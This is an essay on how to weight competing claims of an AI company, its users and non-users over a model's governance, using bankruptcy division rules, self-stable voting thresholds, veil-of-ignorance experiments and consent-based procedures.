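Courts face a related problem when a debtor dies owing more than the estate is worth. They start from each creditor's claim and apply a rule that reduces the claims to fit the estate, without asking the creditors what the others deserve.

Suppose an AI company claims all the say over a model and its users claim half. The two claims add up to 150 percent, and three well-known rules divide the 100 percent differently:

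| Rule | Company | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional division | 67% | 33% |
| Contested garment | 75% | 25% |
| Equal awards | 50% | 50% |

Proportional division gives each party the same fraction of its claim, here two-thirds. Secular legal systems typically divide estates this way, according to *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*. The contested-garment rule comes from a Talmudic case in which one person claims a whole garment and another claims half. Users here claim only half, which concedes the other half to the company, so the two parties split only the half they both claim. Equal awards gives everyone the same amount, up to what each claimed.

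Each rule has a rationale. Proportional division counts every percentage point claimed as equally good, the contested-garment rule is based on what each party has conceded, and equal awards treats the claimants as equals whatever the size of their claims. In *Fair Distribution*, the economist Hervé Moulin cites Aristotle's maxim that people should be treated unequally in proportion to "the relevant similarities and differences", and warns against reading "proportion" too literally. The three rules rest on different views of which differences are relevant, and the claims alone can't determine which view is right.

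The rules also need claims to start from. A court can check a creditor's claim against a contract, but no document shows whether users are owed half the say over a model. If users claimed all of it, every rule would give them 50 percent, a gain of 17 points under proportional division and 25 under the contested-garment rule. They would gain nothing under equal awards, which is an argument for that rule where nobody can check the claims. The division also depends on who is counted as a claimant. If non-users claimed everything while users still claimed half, proportional division would give the company 40 percent, users 20 and non-users 40.

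### Rules that would survive a vote on themselves

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock noticed in 1962 that a society that votes on its voting rule needs a rule for that vote too. One possible way to stop this regress is to find a rule that would win a vote held under that same rule. Barberà and Jackson call such rules self-stable in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004).

In their model, a voting rule is the number of votes, s, that a change needs to pass. It is self-stable if, for every other threshold s′,

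number of voters who prefer s′ to s < s

People vote on the threshold before they know which changes will come up. Each voter knows only how likely she is to favor a change, and she wants to be on the winning side as often as possible.

Suppose four of ten voters are cautious and favor change 1 percent of the time, while six are eager and favor it 99 percent of the time. An eager voter's ideal threshold is four votes. If only three people support a change, they are almost certainly all eager, so the chance that she is one of them is slightly under half, and she would rather the change failed. If four support it, her chance is about two-thirds, and she would rather it passed. By similar reasoning, cautious voters want a threshold of eight.

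A simple majority of 6 isn't self-stable in this group, because the six eager voters have just enough votes to lower the threshold to 4. A threshold of 4 isn't self-stable either, because the four cautious voters can then raise it. Thresholds of 7 and 8 are both self-stable, because the eager voters dislike them but have only six votes.

So a group can have more than one self-stable rule, and these can be far apart. With five cautious and eleven eager voters, thresholds of 6, 12, 13 and 14 votes would each survive a vote on themselves, so the group would keep whichever one it started with. This also weakens the idea that people can answer the regress argument by starting with any reasonable rule and correcting it later. Two groups with identical members could start with different rules, correct them repeatedly, and never arrive at the same one.

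Some groups have no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson describe five voters, three of whom favor change half the time, a fourth three-eighths of the time and a fifth three-sixteenths of the time. Their ideal thresholds for approving a change are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 votes. If the threshold is 3, the first three voters lower it to 2, but at 2 the last two have enough votes to raise it again. Four of the five would lower a threshold of 4 to 3, and everyone would raise a threshold of 1 or lower one of 5, so no threshold is self-stable.

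California's voting rule for local school bonds proved unstable in practice. Until 2000, the bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. That year, 53.4 percent voted to lower it to 55 percent, a majority too small to pass a school bond under either requirement.

Barberà and Jackson show that any group can have a stable voting rule if it uses a separate, stricter rule for amendments. Deciding ordinary questions by simple majority and requiring unanimity to change that threshold is stable in every group, because at least one voter always opposes raising the threshold and at least one opposes lowering it. But this stability comes from giving each voter a veto, and Barberà and Jackson don't claim that stable rules are better than others. They also assume equal weights, since each voter in their model has one vote.

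If the parties vote on their own weights, the weights that last can favor the strongest parties. Suppose the company, paying users, governments and non-users have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and 51 votes can change the weights. The company and paying users could use their combined 70 votes to take all the votes from the other two and split the 100 votes 57 to 43. The company could then use its 57 votes to take the rest, and nobody else could undo it. Paying users who saw this coming would insist on a split of 50 votes each, which neither side could later change alone. Either result would last and leave non-users with nothing.

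A theorem by the economist Semih Koray is more discouraging still. In *Self-selective social choice functions* (2000), Koray proved that among rules that treat all options alike and choose an option everyone likes best whenever there is one, only dictatorships would always choose themselves over rival rules. A dictatorship passes this test because a dictator asked to choose a rule can choose the one that gives her what she wants. A rule that doesn't choose itself is inconsistent in a sense, but passing the test doesn't show that a rule is good in any other way.

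### Choosing without knowing which party one will be

People usually prefer rules that favor them, so a fairer test might be to ask what they would choose without knowing which party they belonged to. Philosophers call this choosing behind a veil of ignorance, and economists have approximated it in the laboratory. In *Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Weber (2014) studied choices of voting systems for assemblies in which each group sends a representative. He found that participants who knew their group mostly chose systems that favored it, while those who didn't mostly gave larger groups more voting power than the leading theory recommends. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues found that people behind the veil adjust the voting rule to the gains and losses a policy could bring.

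These experiments are good evidence that not knowing one's own position removes a lot of bias, but the experimenters had to decide what participants would not know. Someone behind the veil needs to know which positions she might occupy and how likely each one is. Suppose a new default would make three users 2 units better off each and leave one non-user 5 units worse off. If she is equally likely to be any of the four people, she expects to gain 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 5 = 0.25 units, so she accepts it. If she is equally likely to be a user or a non-user, she expects to lose 1.5 units, so she rejects it.

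The probabilities in this calculation are the weights. Giving every person the same chance already weights people equally, while giving every nation the same chance weights nations equally. Leaving out children, animals or future people means deciding that nobody behind the veil could turn out to be one of them. John Rawls, the American philosopher who made the veil famous, wanted people behind it to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The default fails under that rule because the non-user's loss is the worst outcome, but this result depends on a judgment that the worst-off person comes first.

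### Unanimous consent

If everyone freely agrees to a set of weights, no one needs to decide whose opinion counts for more. According to Barberà and Jackson, Buchanan and Tullock avoided their own problem this way, by concentrating on full consent. In ordinary life, consent is a good source of weights. If Alice and George both signed their partnership agreement and either could have declined, their shares of 2/5 and 3/5 need no further justification.

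Requiring everyone's agreement is also a way of counting reports, since it gives each party a veto. This is fair among partners who lose little by refusing a deal. But non-users can't opt out of a model that the company is free to release without their consent, so their agreement would show only that they preferred the company's terms to no terms at all. Unanimity also protects the existing weights, because the company can veto any arrangement that gives it less than it already has.

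Seeking the consent of eight billion people would also be hopeless, since a single holdout could block any agreement. Representatives could sign on people's behalf, but somebody would have to decide how many people each one spoke for. Consent works best within a small group whose membership nobody disputes. A company and a business customer can agree on who controls a chatbot's tone, but they can't consent on behalf of the people the chatbot will discuss.

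### What procedures can do

None of these methods produces weights without an earlier judgment about who counts and how, but several are useful once someone has made that judgment.

Procedures can show people that their views are inconsistent. One employee at 412 Food Rescue favored recipients' income and poverty when she wrote down explicit rules, but paid more attention to travel time when she chose between particular organizations. After comparing a model based on her rules with one based on her choices, she decided that the second was closer to what mattered in practice. Her colleagues found that some of them had been favoring mid-sized organizations and others larger ones, although all were supposed to be following the same mission. An AI company could look for similar inconsistencies by asking its staff to write down weights for users and non-users and then judge particular cases.

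Procedures can also narrow the range of possible weights. If everyone accepts that the company's claim is 100 percent and the users' claim is 50 percent, all three rules for conflicting claims give the company between 50 and 75 percent, so the parties no longer need to argue about 30 or 90 percent. In the group of four cautious and six eager voters, the test of self-stability rules out eight of the ten possible thresholds. These narrower ranges are only as good as the claims and the list of voters used to produce them.

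Taking part can also make people accept the result. All the participants in the food study said that the charity's openness and its decision to include several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and raised their trust. One volunteer noticed that the staff's models gave less weight to poverty, income and access to food than hers did. This lowered her trust in the charity, but she still called the algorithm fair because people had built it together.

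A defender of procedures can use this to make a strong case that nobody needs to show that the staff deserve 46 percent instead of 40, even if nobody can. Few Americans think two senators per state is the only just number, yet the laws the Senate passes are still binding. People who disagree about what is right need decisions they can all accept. If the people living under a set of weights accept how it came about, that may be enough to make it legitimate, in which case the regress does no harm.

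This is true of many ordinary decisions, and it explains why a company would do better to consult people than to search for a perfect formula. But acceptance counts for less when people had no real alternative, or when their goodwill has little to do with the weights. One donor judged the food algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. Eight participants came to view the charity more favorably, some because they had seen how hard its decisions were. These are reasonable reactions, but an AI company could produce them with a friendly consultation even if it then ignored most of the answers. Lee and colleagues call a policy legitimate when the people concerned have good reason to support it, so their support alone is not enough.

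The reply also depends on whose acceptance is enough. The staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organizations accepted an algorithm that decides where food goes, but the people who eat the food were not asked. If legitimacy requires their acceptance too, someone has to say so before the consultation begins and give a reason that doesn't depend on its results. An AI company that asks only its users whether its weights are acceptable has already decided that no one else's acceptance is needed.
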